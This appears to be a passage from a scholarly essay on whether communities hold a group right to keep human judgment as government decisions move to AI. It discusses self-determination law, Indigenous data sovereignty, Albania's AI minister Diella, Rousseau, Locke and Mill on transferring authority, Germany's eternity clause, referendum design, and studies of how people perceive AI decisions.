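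Now suppose the nation's elected government buys the same system from a foreign company. The covenants place their duties on states, and the nation's own government made this choice, so the purchase looks like an exercise of self-determination. It becomes harder to defend if the company can change how the system weighs cases without asking, or if the nation can no longer govern without it. The company's home state could then pressure the nation by threatening to cut off the service, which would bring the case much closer to interference by another state.

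A people's moral claim to self-determination may cover more than the treaties do. Maguire (2024), in *Self-Determination and the Value of Nationality*, argues that people who share a nationality have an intrinsically valuable relationship, which gives them a presumptive claim against interference in their collective affairs. A company that quietly changed a nation's bail policy would seem to interfere as much as a foreign ministry that did the same, but a company that carried out the policy it was given would not be interfering.

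Finally, suppose the nation builds its own system and its parliament gives the system instructions. If citizens debate the instructions, can change them and see the changes take effect, good government by AI need not violate the right on any of the three accounts. Instructing the system matters more than building it, because a people could give detailed instructions to foreign software, or build its own and then leave it alone for decades.

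In the second case, later citizens would live under aims that their grandparents chose. Lovett and Zuehl compare their perfect algorithm to the "dead hand of the past," a familiar complaint about constitutions that are too hard to amend. To remain an author of its laws, a people must be able to revise the system's aims, and enough of its members must understand the work to know what to revise.

The legal right is hardest to apply when a people's own government gradually moves decisions to AI and no outsider is involved. *Participation in International Governance and the Logic of Self-Determination* describes the internal aspect of the right as including "authentic self-government" and fair representation in legislatures, executives and courts. Someone who thinks the right applies here could argue that nobody is represented in a court that consists of software. But that argument treats a rule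 about which people get to hold office as a requirement that officeholders be human, and the covenants don't contain that requirement.

The invented county has a further problem, because its residents are not a people in the usual legal sense. They are part of a national people, which could decide to let its counties use AI. Professions are not peoples either. For these groups, the right of self-determination is only an analogy, and they need another argument for a right of their own.

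### Indigenous control of data and AI

Indigenous peoples have the strongest legal basis for objecting to AI that their own state adopts. If a national child-protection agency replaced a council of elders with software that decides where to place Indigenous children, the people could object without showing that the software placed children badly. Article 18 of the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples protects the council as a decision-making institution, and Article 19 requires the agency to seek the people's consent first. Such rights are hard to enforce, as the Lubicon Lake Band in Canada and the Ogiek in Kenya have found.

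Article 46 limits this right. A people must respect everyone's human rights when exercising it, and the Declaration does not support breaking up a state. If the elders' council placed a child in danger, she would still be entitled to protection, even though the council's authority is collective.

Much of the Indigenous work on AI so far has concerned data. Article 31 of the Declaration gives Indigenous peoples a right to control their cultural heritage and traditional knowledge, including oral traditions, designs and knowledge of plants and animals. Developers who train a model on recordings of a people's stories can affect the whole people, even if each speaker agreed to be recorded. A speaker can consent to the use of her own voice, but she may not have the right to share the stories on her own.

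The Global Indigenous Data Alliance, a network of Indigenous researchers and organisations, published the CARE principles (collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics) in 2019. They supplement the earlier FAIR principles, under which researchers should make data findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable so that it is easier to share. The CARE principles add to these by addressing who benefits from the sharing and who may refuse it.

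In New Zealand, the Māori data sovereignty network Te Mana Raraunga holds that Māori should govern data about Māori people, language and resources. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster, applied a similar idea when it collected recordings from speakers of the Māori language, built its own speech-recognition tools and kept control of the data under a licence based on guardianship. The community used its authority to develop AI on its own terms, so its case is closer to that of the nation that instructs its own system than to a refusal of AI.

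The subject received wider attention in 2025, when the UN devoted its annual day for Indigenous peoples to AI. That December, Kriebitz, Corrigan and colleagues argued in *Cultural Rights and the Rights to Development in the Age of AI* (2025) that human rights research had given too little attention to AI's effects on culture and development. They pointed out that cultural rights belong to communities as well as individuals, and cited Article 23 of the Declaration, which gives Indigenous peoples a right to set their own priorities for development. A people could rely on that article to adopt or reject an AI tool for its clinics.

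A people can control its data without controlling the decisions made with it. It might license its records to the child-protection agency on good terms, receive a fair share of the benefits and still find that software now decides where its children live. It could also keep the elders' council in charge of those decisions while letting outside researchers use the records freely. Articles 18 and 19 concern who makes the decision, so they are closer than the data principles to a group right to keep human judgment. But they still leave the choice to the people, whose council could consult the software or let it decide.

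## Whether a people may vote to transfer its judgment

If a people has the right to choose whether AI makes its decisions, it may choose to let AI do so. In 2021, researchers at IE University in Spain found that 51% of Europeans supported replacing at least some politicians with AI. Lechterman reports in *The Perfect Politician* that support was over 75% in China, 40% in the United States and 31% in Britain.

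The survey is a weak guide to how people would vote now. Respondents answered more than a year before the release of ChatGPT, so few of them had discussed a policy with a capable AI system. Some may simply have been expressing a low opinion of politicians. And someone willing to replace a few legislators with software might still want to be able to vote the software out.

The proposed group right forbids the wholesale transfer of a group's judgment unless the group agrees, so it matters what the group agrees to. If residents vote to let AI decide bail cases for five years, they waive their right for that period and delegate the decisions. If they vote never to decide bail cases again, they alienate their authority.

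### Albania's virtual minister

Albania has gone furthest in giving AI a political title. Its government launched Diella as a chatbot in January 2025 and made it a cabinet minister later that year. Prime Minister Edi Rama has said Diella will eventually help monitor state purchases and evaluate tenders, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026). Albanians never voted directly on the appointment. When Rama presented Diella to parliament, opposition members protested so loudly that the speaker suspended the debate after 25 minutes.

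Diella's title transferred very little authority. A decree made Rama responsible for the system, and AlgorithmWatch's *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade* concluded after two weeks that it was "not really part of the government." Thirty-nine opposition members asked the Constitutional Court to annul the relevant parts of the decrees. The court refused on 8 October 2026 but stressed that using AI cannot create, expand, transfer or replace public powers, as Albanian Daily News reported in *Albania’s Constitutional Court Rejects Opposition Bid to Overturn ‘Diella’ Appointment* (2026).

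In its full reasons, published in November, the court called Diella a program without legal capacity that processes data for public procurement. The constitutional rules on who may be a minister therefore don't apply to it. Two judges dissented and would have annulled the provisions, according to Zëri's *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026).

The ruling addresses legal authority more than practice. A tool with no legal powers can still decide every tender if the officials who hold those powers always accept its rankings. IntelliNews noted in August 2026 that the government had not yet fully explained how Diella would oversee tenders, so it was hard to tell how much the officials would still decide.

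Diella also tests the hope that software is harder to bribe than politicians, which Lechterman lists among the attractions of automated candidates. Prosecutors accuse senior officials at the agency that developed Diella of rigging tenders for a criminal group. Diella's own development is not among the suspect tenders, and nobody had been indicted by August. Whatever the outcome, people still build and maintain an AI minister, and someone could bribe them instead. Rama still defended Diella at the United Nations in September, saying that it would make public services more accessible and the state more accountable (Zëri's *Rama* (2026)).

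### The case for a better ruler

Lechterman imagines a far more capable system, the "algocrat", which has read everything people have digitised and governs by its own judgment of justice and the common good. It considers citizens' wishes but doesn't have to follow them. Two of the main defences of democracy are hard to use against such a ruler.

One defence of democracy is that it tends to respect rights, keep the peace and make people prosperous more reliably than other systems do. People who hold this view can object to giving AI political power because current AI is biased and easy to manipulate. But if engineers solved those problems, the same view would imply a moral obligation to hand that power over.

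The other defence appeals to equality. A king has more power than his subjects, which suggests that he is wiser or matters more than they do. The algocrat is not a person and doesn't live among its subjects or collect privileges, so its rule would not place any citizen above another.

The appeal to equality is stronger than this suggests as long as people own, train and repair the system, because those people would have power that their neighbours lacked. The argument from results also has a problem, because somebody has to check the results. In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026) compares a superintelligent ruler with a central bank. Legislators can hold a central bank to account because inflation figures are public and staff economists can help assess them. A system far more capable than its overseers may be the only one able to tell whether the official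 measures of success still track what people care about.

In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, a guest essay for the research group Forethought, the pseudonymous writer Bentham's Bulldog (2026) makes a much more ambitious case for transfer. He argues that AI should make most high-stakes decisions if it reflects on moral questions and changes its values in response to good arguments. Such AI could be more virtuous and intelligent than people, and fast enough to cope with very rapid technological change. His most persuasive argument is that nearly every past society did things that now seem monstrous, such as torturing criminals or persecuting people for their religion, and it would be surprising if ours were an exception.

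Bentham's Bulldog sets six conditions for a handoff:

- Strong evidence shows that the AI isn't secretly pursuing other aims.
- It is good at philosophy and wants to find the moral truth.
- It remains willing to revise its values.
- Its preferences are coherent over time.
- It is intelligent enough for the decisions it receives.
- It has already made good decisions where less was at stake, for example in running a company.

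None of the six requires that people be able to take the decisions back. The third protects them from an AI that stops learning, but doesn't help them if they change their minds.

The essay has several answers to the worry that a handoff would disenfranchise humans. Digital minds may one day vastly outnumber people, so excluding them from power would disenfranchise far more beings. People already hand decisions to elected representatives, and few object that children can't vote. On some plausible views, only the quality of the decisions matters, not who makes them.

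The argument about digital minds depends on their being conscious and numerous, so it does not apply to a county that buys software for its benefits office. The comparison with representatives supports delegating judgment but not giving it up permanently, because voters can remove a representative at the next election. Children's exclusion from voting also ends when they grow up.

Bentham's Bulldog also suggests a compromise in which humans keep control of the solar system and AI decides how to use the resources beyond it. All the decisions that a county or a people now makes concern Earth, so a group right to keep human judgment over them would fit within this compromise.

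A county that expects AI to be more accurate also doesn't have to hand over the whole decision. A bail decision is partly a forecast of whether the defendant will return to court. If software forecasts this better than bail officers do, delegating the forecast would improve accuracy. Later events can show whether the forecast was right, but not how much risk of a missed court date justifies jail. The county could let AI estimate the risk and still decide for itself what level is too high.

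### What Rousseau and Locke thought a people could transfer

In *The Social Contract* (1762), Jean-Jacques Rousseau argued that a people can transfer its power but not its will. It can want what a ruler wants today, but it can't commit itself to wanting whatever the ruler wants tomorrow. If it simply promises to obey, it has a master and stops being a people. His argument rules out handing over a people's will to any ruler, including a good one.

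Rousseau thought that only the people could make laws, which are general, and that they should delegate particular cases to a government, whose power they could limit, change or take back. Each of the county's 40,000 yearly decisions concerns a particular case. Rousseau could therefore accept an AI system that made all of them under standards the residents had set, but not one that set the standards itself, for instance by deciding how much a sibling at a school counts relative to a long bus ride.

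Rousseau argued that a people cannot transfer its will, but he applied this to elected parliaments too, and mocked the English for being free only during elections. Anyone who accepts representative government has already rejected part of his argument, and needs another reason to object to a revocable AI legislature.

A supporter of AI might reply that the people need not bind their will, because software can track what they want. Slater (2025) imagines such a system in *Political Decision-making, Lottocracy, and AI*. The system, called Landru, designs policy from data about the whole population. Its proposals are so good that politicians start to adopt them unchanged, and eventually citizens vote in a referendum to defer to Landru automatically.

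Slater thinks this society would lose some of its autonomy because it would no longer authorise its own policies. He compares it to an employer who lets an assistant make important decisions that would normally be hers. The assistant doesn't wrong her, but she may feel that something is missing, even when she would have decided the same way. The citizens could keep their autonomy by authorising the policies themselves, perhaps by a vote, as long as somebody can explain the policies to them. This test is demanding, since few voters understand the tax code their human legislators passed. It would be easier to meet for a handful of standards a year than for everything the county does.

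Landru may also have no settled popular will to track. *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* (Revel and Pénigaud, 2025) argues that a collective will does not exist independently of the procedures used to express it. Polls and language models both rely on assumptions about what makes an answer representative. A system that reads the people's preferences and acts on them therefore also helps decide what the people want.

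John Locke's *Second Treatise of Government* (1689) argues that a legislature can't transfer its power to anyone else, because the people gave it power "only to make laws, and not to make legislators." By similar reasoning, the county's board would exceed its authority if it let a vendor set bail policy. A referendum might be different, because Locke allowed a people to give lawmaking power to one person, a few or many, including for a limited time.

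Locke still put two limits on the power a people could hand over. First, nobody can give a ruler more power than he has over himself, and Locke thought that nobody has arbitrary power over his own life because people belong to God, a premise many readers now reject. Second, the people always keep the power to remove a legislature that betrays their trust. So a people could vote for an AI lawmaker, but not for one they could never remove.

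### Mill on selling oneself into slavery

John Stuart Mill reached a similar conclusion without the theology. In *On Liberty* (1859), he argued that society should usually let people make bad bargains out of respect for their freedom. But a man who sells himself into slavery gives up any later use of his freedom. "It is not freedom," Mill wrote, "to be allowed to alienate his freedom." He concluded that the usual reason for respecting the man's choice doesn't apply, so the law should not enforce the contract.

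In one respect, Mill's argument is weaker against a vote for AI government than against slavery. A slave loses control of his work, movements and body, whereas citizens under AI rule might still choose their jobs, partners and religions. They would lose their share in public decisions, which was already small.

In another respect, the argument against such a vote is stronger than Mill's argument against selling oneself into slavery. Mill's slave gives up only his own freedom, but a majority also gives up the authority of people who voted against it. If 55% of a nation votes for permanent AI rule, the other 45% lose their share of public decisions without having agreed to it.

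In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), Mill imagined a despot of superhuman ability who managed a nation's affairs perfectly. He objected that the people would become passive, because they would have no reason to think about public questions if their thoughts could make no difference. This objection also counts against a long delegation, as does Donahue's concern about a people's moral record. But Mill did not condemn a temporary dictatorship in an extreme emergency, so he did not think every grant of great power was a form of slavery.

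### The claim of later generations

A permanent transfer would bind later generations as well as the people who voted for it. In a letter to James Madison in 1789, Thomas Jefferson argued that the earth belongs to the living and that no generation may bind the next. He calculated from mortality tables that half the adults alive at any time would be dead in about 19 years, and proposed that every constitution and law expire after that time. Madison replied that this would cause constant instability, and that later generations often benefit from the debts they inherit.

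A county may lose half of a referendum's voters even sooner, because people also move away. If 4% of those remaining die or leave each year, about half are left after 17 years.

However, many acceptable public decisions, such as building a dam, also bind later generations. The next generation can demolish the dam, or at least decide what to do about it, but permanent AI rule would take away its authority to respond at all. The claim of later generations is therefore a strong objection to alienation, but it doesn't rule out a delegation that they can end.

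A people that votes to transfer its judgment must be able to end the transfer in practice as well as in law. Crootof (2019) argues in *"Cyborg Justice" and the Risk of Technological-Legal Lock-In* that rules become harder to change once they are translated into algorithms. Human judges can change how they apply a rule as social norms shift. If courts build today's reading of a rule into software, they may keep applying that reading after most people think it is wrong.

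### Why anyone would want a permanent transfer

If AI governs well, voters with a right to take power back can keep renewing its authority, but they could also panic after one well-publicised mistake and bring back a worse government. A revocable arrangement may also be less useful for settling conflicts. Bentham's Bulldog suggests that people with different moral views might all agree to let AI decide, each expecting it to take their side. Such a deal would not last long if anyone disappointed could leave.

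An example with invented numbers shows when a permanent transfer might be worthwhile. Over 50 years, a good AI system makes a nation 10 units a year better off than human government, and a bad one makes it 50 units a year worse off. If voters can revoke the transfer, they mistakenly give up 10 years of government by a good system but escape a bad one after five years.

| | The system is good | The system is bad |
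|---|---|---|
| Permanent transfer | +500 | −2,500 |
| Revocable transfer | +400 | −250 |

If there is a 10% chance that the system is bad, the permanent transfer is worth 200 units on average and the revocable one is worth 335. If the chance is only 1%, the permanent transfer is better, with an average of 470 units compared with about 394. The two are equal when the chance is slightly above 4%.

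Someone who cares only about results could therefore favour a permanent transfer, but only if they were very confident in the system. Rost's point about checking makes such confidence hard to justify, because the more capable the system, the less able its overseers are to test it. The example also assumes that voters notice a bad system within five years. If they can no longer tell good decisions from bad ones, the right to take power back is worth much less.

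### The limits in German law

Some constitutions forbid a people to abolish its self-government by ordinary means. The "eternity clause" in Germany's Basic Law of 1949, Article 79(3), bars even a unanimous parliament from passing amendments that would affect certain principles, including human dignity, democracy and the rule that all state authority comes from the people.

The drafters had seen how a parliament could give up its power. In March 1933 the Reichstag passed the Enabling Act, which let Hitler's cabinet make laws without the Reichstag. The act needed a two-thirds majority and was due to expire in 1937, but neither safeguard worked once the government could lock up its opponents. The government kept the Communist deputies out by arrest and intimidation. The Social Democrats who were present voted against the act despite the intimidation, but it still received the required majority.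 By the time the Reichstag renewed the act in 1937, it had no opposition parties left.

The Federal Constitutional Court applied the eternity clause to a much milder transfer in 2009. The Treaty of Lisbon gave further powers to the European Union, and several citizens challenged Germany's approval of it, relying on their individual right to vote for the Bundestag, the national parliament. The court agreed that a parliament could lose so many powers that voting for it would no longer mean much. It also agreed that any voter could complain of this without showing that a particular European law had harmed her.

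The court upheld the treaty but found that the accompanying German law gave parliament too little say in later European decisions. It also listed subjects on which Germany must keep real room to decide, including criminal law, the use of force, basic taxing and spending, social policy, and cultural matters such as schools and family law. It noted that member states could still leave the European Union.

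A German voter might use the same reasoning if the Bundestag gave AI the final say over the criminal code. That reasoning would be harder to use if the Bundestag kept all its powers but simply approved whatever the software drafted, because a court would have to find that habit can deprive a parliament of real power as effectively as a treaty can. The judgment protects the powers of a national parliament, so it would do little to help a county. Separate rules cover officials and judges.

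The judgment is still useful for thinking about who may complain. In Albania, 39 members of parliament lacked standing to bring a dispute between branches of government. In Germany, a single voter could ask a court to protect an authority she shared with everyone else. This resembles Réaume's account of minority schooling, in which one person may enforce a right that exists for the community's sake. The voter doesn't control the outcome, because the court decides whether parliament has given up too much.

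### Whether the ban is itself undemocratic

A democrat can object that how to be governed is a people's most important choice, and that a constitution which removes it treats citizens as children. The Basic Law's history adds to the objection. Sixty-five voting delegates drafted the text, the state parliaments approved it without a referendum, and its eternity clause still limits more than 80 million people. If no generation may bind the next, that clause seems as objectionable as permanent rule by AI.

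A ban on permanently transferring judgment to AI and a permanent transfer both bind later generations, but the transfer binds them far more. The ban removes one option and leaves later voters free to decide everything else, including whether to try AI government for ten years, while the transfer leaves them nothing to decide. The majority that votes for the transfer also has no better claim to authority than the majority that would have voted 20 years later, so it would be giving away authority that was only partly its own.

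The ban has drawbacks. If permanent AI rule would be better, the ban makes everyone worse off, as in the example where the chance of a bad system is 1%. Judges would also decide which transfers count as permanent, and might block harmless ones. A narrow ban reduces this danger. It could let voters delegate as much as they like, provided they can take the decisions back.

Article 146 of the Basic Law also allows the German people to replace it with a new constitution. In the Lisbon judgment, the court said that Germany could join a European federal state only through such a decision by the people, and left open whether the eternity clause's principles would limit even that decision. No clause can physically stop a determined people from starting again, but one can prevent a parliament from giving up self-government through a series of ordinary laws, which is the more likely way for decisions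 to pass to AI.

### A county referendum

Suppose the invented county had held a referendum, before its offices delegated anything, on whether AI should make all bail, benefits, planning and school decisions. Half of the 140,000 eligible voters vote, and 52% of them say yes. The measure passes with 36,400 votes, or 26% of the electorate.

The county probably could not permanently give up its legal authority, because a state can usually restore or reassign a county's powers. It is more likely to keep its authority but lose the ability to use it. The contract would therefore have to do more than let the board cancel it. It would also have to give the county its records in a usable format and let it inspect how the system weighs cases. Rost similarly argues, about AI at a much larger scale, that a formal override is not enough if nobody has the practical capacity to use it. In *The Artificial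 Voter*, which is about when AI systems might be given votes of their own, Lebrun also considers whether legitimacy requires a right to demand justification as well as a right to revoke.

The county also needs people who can take the work back. Suppose 100 officers used to make the decisions, and each experienced officer can train three new ones a year, who can then train others. If the county keeps ten officers, it has 40 after one year and 160 after two, so it can recover within two years. If it keeps two, it needs three years. If it keeps none, it has to hire from its neighbours, who may have delegated their decisions too.

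Those ten officers need practice, which is a problem in the bail court. If they decided a tenth of the cases and made typical mistakes, they would needlessly jail about four more people a year than the software would. They could instead write decisions on copies of real files before seeing the software's answers, without affecting any defendant. This would preserve their skill, but they wouldn't have to answer for the results as they would in a real case. In the school office, where there is often no agreed right answer, they could decide real cases with much less harm.

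An expiry date would let later residents decide whether to continue the transfer. Rost notes that emergency powers tend to persist because the means of ending them are weaker than the means of granting them. Expiry corrects this by returning the decisions to humans unless voters renew the transfer. If the transfer lasts eight years and the county needs two years to rebuild its staff, it should vote on renewal by the sixth year. If it voted in the eighth, residents would have to choose between the software and a bail court with ten officers.

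Residents should also vote on each office separately. A resident may be happy for AI to calculate rent benefits but not to decide who goes to jail, and a single question would force her to accept or reject both. With separate votes, however, residents could approve four sensible delegations without noticing that together they leave the county with almost no decisions of its own. Later ballots could list the decisions the county has already handed over.

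A supermajority is the least useful of these conditions. A 60% threshold would require 42,000 yes votes instead of just over 35,000, which protects the county from a narrow or passing majority. But it doesn't help residents reverse the decision later, and it could make that harder if ending the transfer also took 60%. If support for AI then fell to 45%, the other 55% could not bring the human officers back. A simple majority should therefore be enough to end the transfer.

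A higher threshold makes more sense for a transfer that would be long or slow to reverse. For a short transfer that the county could easily end, it mainly gives a minority a veto. If 55% voted for AI under a 60% rule, 38,500 people would still have to live under human decisions they had voted to replace.

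## Members who prefer decisions by AI

Suppose the residents of the invented county assert their right, and the benefits office goes back to human caseworkers. A woman who has lost her job applies for help with her rent. The software would have answered the next day, but the caseworkers need eight weeks, and her landlord is threatening to evict her. A caseworker also didn't believe her the last time she applied, and she expects software to be fairer. She asks the office to let the software decide, but a clerk refuses, saying that the community has a right to human judgment.

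She is part of that community and would gladly give up her share of the right. But members control the right jointly, so no one member can insist on human officers or release the office from having to use them. She can reasonably ask why her neighbours' interest in judging together should determine when she gets help with her rent.

### Huq's case against a right to a human decision

*A Right to a Human Decision* (Huq, 2020) makes the most thorough argument for the side of a member who prefers decisions by AI. Huq argues that people choose a system's design, training data and goals, so no decision comes purely from a machine. To be useful, a right to a human decision would therefore have to guarantee that a person looks at the case after the system has classified it. Huq considers four kinds of reasons for this guarantee and rejects each as a general justification.

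One reason members might prefer decisions by AI is accuracy. Huq finds that software often makes fewer errors than people on predictions both can make, such as whether a defendant will return to court. American courts promise a procedure that keeps errors at an acceptable level overall, not a correct decision for each person. Someone who cares about accuracy may therefore have more reason to ask for software than for a person.

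An individual also has an interest in taking part in a decision about her and giving her reasons. Huq doubts that a human hearing always respects her more. An official who processes hundreds of welfare claims may rank her in minutes, air her failings and dislike her, whereas software doesn't judge her as a person. But she may have information that the software lacks. Huq discusses Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman whom an automated background check flagged by mistake. She lost housing assistance until a conscientious official looked into it.

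Huq replies that reviewers also introduce errors, which have to be counted too. After the US Supreme Court made the federal sentencing guidelines non-binding in 2005, differences between judges' sentences grew sharply, and in some places almost doubled. Studies found that probation officers made risk predictions less accurate when they overrode them. Huq also expects wealth, education and class to affect who appeals, so a right of review may not help people like Taylor.

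Critics' third objection is that decisions should rest on evidence about the individual, not on statistics. Huq points out that governments already use population statistics to justify seat-belt and vaccination rules. He is more concerned when officials use statistics to establish what somebody did. If people can be punished whether or not they broke the law, the threat of punishment won't deter them. But governments mostly use machine learning to predict, so this problem arises in few of its uses.

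Finally, Huq considers automation's effects on society. It makes state power cheaper to use, may lead officials to trust its results too readily and favours organisations that already have data and computers. It may also stop the law from adapting. Huq shares some of these worries but thinks an individual right is the wrong remedy, because individuals pressing separate cases are unlikely to correct an imbalance of power.

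He tentatively suggests a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" instead. The system would need sound training data and would have to meet the industry's usual standards and respect due process, privacy and equality. The county's claimant could complain if the software was bad, but she would have no right to a caseworker.

### What the argument leaves of the group claim

Much of this concerns only the personal right. The group claim doesn't depend on accurate officials, dignified hearings or reviewers who discover missing facts. But less accurate decisions can still harm members of the group. Huq reports that in 2018 the city of Flint, Michigan, gave in to community pressure and stopped using an effective machine-learning tool for finding defective water pipes. The people who then chose where to dig found far fewer, so some households kept their bad pipes for longer.

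Huq's point that people shape every system also bears on the group claim, where it helps the county. If a vendor's engineers made many of the choices in the bail software, the county has handed part of its judgment to people who don't answer to its residents.

In his discussion of social effects, the most relevant part, he doubts that dispersed individuals can act together by using individual rights, which is a reason to consider a right they hold as a group. But he also argues that other institutions could serve the same purpose. Audits could catch officials who approve whatever the software recommends, and lawmakers could break up concentrations of power. If these measures are enough, the county needs them rather than a group right. A defender of the right has to reply that residents of an audited county may be well governed without judging anything together.

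Huq also excludes decisions with an ethical component, because in 2020 he saw no prospect that machine learning could make them well. His argument therefore wouldn't cover the county's school placements. Current systems can weigh ethical questions, so the better reason to exclude the placements is that residents disagree about what makes a good one.

### Asking for a robot judge

Cary Coglianese, who studies regulation, supports Huq in The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision*. He expects that many people would prefer automated government when the human alternative gives them only cursory attention or makes them wait years. He suggests that people may eventually demand a right to decisions by machine.

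His evidence from actual use is eBay's automated tool for disputes between buyers and sellers. Customers who use it are apparently more likely to return to eBay than customers who never have a dispute. This suggests that people accept automation for small disputes on a platform they chose to use. It is weaker evidence about bail or rent, where nobody chooses the office that decides. Even a large number of arbitrations by AI would be weak evidence of preference, because sellers often write arbitration into their terms of sale, and a shopper could accept an AI arbitrator without noticing.

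The barrister Zoe McCallum makes the case more provocatively in *I would rather be judged by a robot* (Inforrm, 2026), an edited speech from a conference debate. The speech is partly a joke and comes with a note that the views aren't necessarily the authors' own. She argues that an AI judge could know every precedent, apply the law more consistently and give reasons that match how it reached its decision, whereas human judges often construct their reasons afterwards.

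The speech also cites a well-known finding that parole boards are more lenient after lunch, though its own notes list researchers who dispute this. Its figures on judges' backgrounds are more reliable. In 2016, 1.4% of judges were Black, rising to 1.6% in 2026, and 70% of court judges used to be barristers. The backlog in the Crown Court, which tries serious crimes in England and Wales, had reached 80,000 cases by the end of 2025, and some defendants and complainants were waiting three to five years for a trial.

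Delay is the claimant's best argument too, but it doesn't by itself show that she needs AI, because the county could hire more caseworkers. If it won't pay for enough of them to answer in a reasonable time, it is asserting a right to human judgment while making claimants bear most of the burden.

In *I would rather be judged by a robot*, a short reply to the speech, Downes (2026) objects that being judged by a machine still doesn't feel right. He thinks people sense differences between cases that they can't name or explain. This may be true, but it is an awkward defence of the county's right, since judgment includes answering for the result. If a caseworker refuses rent benefit because of something she sensed but can't describe, the claimant has no explanation to challenge.

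### Experiments on human and AI decisions

In *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2022), Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia tested whether people think AI judges are less fair than human judges. They gave participants in the United States a story about John Smith, who wanted a refund for a $2,500 camera, bail on a drug charge or a lighter sentence for manslaughter. He lost in every version. They varied whether a human or an algorithm decided, whether he had a hearing, and whether anyone could follow how the decision-maker weighed the factors. They described both kinds of decision-maker as highly competent.

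Participants rated the human proceedings as fairer than the AI ones. A hearing raised the ratings even when John spoke to a computer, and an understandable decision also raised them. An AI judge that offered both could seem as fair as a human judge who offered neither. In an exploratory analysis, the gap in perceived fairness between human and AI judges depended more on beliefs about accuracy and thoroughness than on whether John had a voice. Chen and colleagues therefore suggest that the gap may shrink as people see evidence that algorithms are accurate.

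*Bridging the human-automation fairness gap*, by Henning and Langenbach, found that giving reasons made public decisions seem fairer to its 4,250 participants across three scenarios, whether a human or a machine had made the decision. The county could therefore make its software more acceptable by having it explain refusals, but it would also gain from asking its caseworkers to explain theirs.

In a newer experiment, *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026) asked 1,919 American job seekers to each make eight choices between two hiring systems that would judge them. The systems differed at random in who decided, how many qualified applicants they wrongly rejected, and what safeguards they offered, so the researchers could estimate how much each feature changed the probability that someone chose a system.

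| Change to the hiring system | Average effect on being chosen (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30% to 10% | +28.5 |
| A human takes part in the decision | +27.2 |
| A human reviews rejections on request | +15.6 |
| Applicants can ask for a human from the start | +12.9 |
| The system explains its decisions | +12.8 |
| An independent body audits it for bias | +6.8 |

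Human involvement mattered about as much as preventing two thirds of the wrongful rejections. People wanted it for more than correcting mistakes, since the advantage of human involvement was 28.5 points when the system wrongly rejected 10% of qualified applicants and 23.9 points when it rejected 30%. The value of a review after rejection stayed about the same as errors became more common. These results count against the prediction that greater accuracy will remove the preference for humans, although the researchers didn't test a system with almost no errors.

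It also makes it harder to dismiss the preference as Huq does when he says the demand for human review might be "little more than an aesthetic preference." People who give up that much accuracy for human involvement, at least in a hypothetical choice, seem to care about more than style. Huq could answer that such preferences change, and that these people's children may find automated decisions ordinary.

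None of this settles the claimant's case. The job seekers' choices were hypothetical, and choosing a human had no downside for them, whereas she has to wait eight weeks. The figures are also averages, so a sizeable minority may have preferred AI. Because the respondents were choosing who would judge their own applications, Wang and colleagues provide evidence for a personal right to a human decision, or at least for the option of one. They didn't ask whether a community should keep human judgment when one of its members would prefer AI.

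### When a group's right burdens its members

Will Kymlicka, a political philosopher who defends minority cultures, distinguishes between internal restrictions, which a group imposes on its own members, and external protections, which shield the group from outsiders. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he is reluctant to accept group rights that restrict members. A right that stops the state government from imposing one bail system on every county is an external protection. The claimant's case looks more like an internal restriction, because the community's right delays a member's rent.

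A defender of the right can reply that it binds the benefits office, not the claimant. She may use AI to fill in her form, check the caseworker's arithmetic or draft an appeal, and a rule against any of these would clearly be an internal restriction. The office's duty to use caseworkers is more like a court's duty to sit in public, which a litigant who wants privacy can't waive. This reply fairly describes who has the duty, but the claimant still has to wait for a caseworker's decision.

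Groups often make decisions that bind their members, which is normal in a democracy. Philosophers worry more when people didn't choose to join and can't easily leave. A tennis player who dislikes her club's rules can find another club. But a planner who leaves her profession may lose her livelihood, and someone who leaves a people may find that others still treat her as a member wherever she goes. County residents are free to move, but a woman who can't pay her rent may be unable to afford it, and a defendant in jail can't move at all. So some of the people who most need a faster or more accurate decision are the least able to leave.

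Members may also have unequal power within the group, a difficulty philosophers call the problem of minorities within minorities. Group rights can strengthen a conservative elite against members it has traditionally kept subordinate, even when those members are a majority, as women often are. Suppose an Indigenous people's council of elders decides where children live after their parents separate, and has long favoured fathers. A mother might prefer that software decide, but the people's right to keep its council would protect the elders' authority against her objection.

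Residents should be cautious when the county's caseworkers and judges speak for the community's right, because these officials have jobs and status to protect. Another reason for caution is that if seven in ten judges come from one branch of the legal profession, as in the figures for England and Wales, what people call the community's judgment may largely be that branch's judgment.

But taking power away from a group assumes that somebody else would serve its members better. If a state agency replaced the elders with software trained on the agency's past decisions, the mother might face the agency's prejudice instead of theirs. She would need evidence about that particular system, not just a promise that AI is neutral.

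Dwight Newman, whose account of group interests includes towns with a strong common life, proposes a test for such conflicts. Under his service principle, a group may make claims on its members only if those claims serve the members' interests. This doesn't let each member veto everything that disadvantages her, because people also have interests as members, which can sometimes matter more than their individual ones. The claimant may well gain something from living in a county that judges for itself.

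Her gain must be worth the wait, though. Claimants face the delay whenever they apply, while neighbours who never need rent benefit face none. It is hard to say that a rule serves these few residents if it repeatedly burdens them to provide a good for everyone else. Newman adds a mutuality principle, which requires a group to consider the well-being of outsiders. That would cover the man from outside the county who appears before its bail court and has no share in the county's right.

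### Human attention as a privilege

*Analog Privilege* (Lévesque, 2024) gives a reason to doubt that letting each person choose between human and AI decisions would be a neutral solution. Analog privilege is the unearned ability to avoid AI and get personal treatment from humans. Poor parents who use publicly funded mental health services may be flagged by a system for possible child mistreatment, while rich parents who pay a private therapist for the same condition never enter its data. Litigants who can't afford lawyers make do with legal software. Prominent social media users can get a human to review their posts, while ordinary users depend on automated moderation.

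Letting claimants in the county choose could produce the same division. Suppose that 12,000 people claim benefits each year and 9,000 of them choose the software. The office then dismisses nine tenths of its caseworkers, although a quarter of the claims still need one. Each remaining caseworker has two and a half times as much work, and the wait grows well beyond eight weeks. A claimant with savings can wait for a human, but one who is about to lose her home can't, so her choice of AI would reflect her lack of money as much as her preference.

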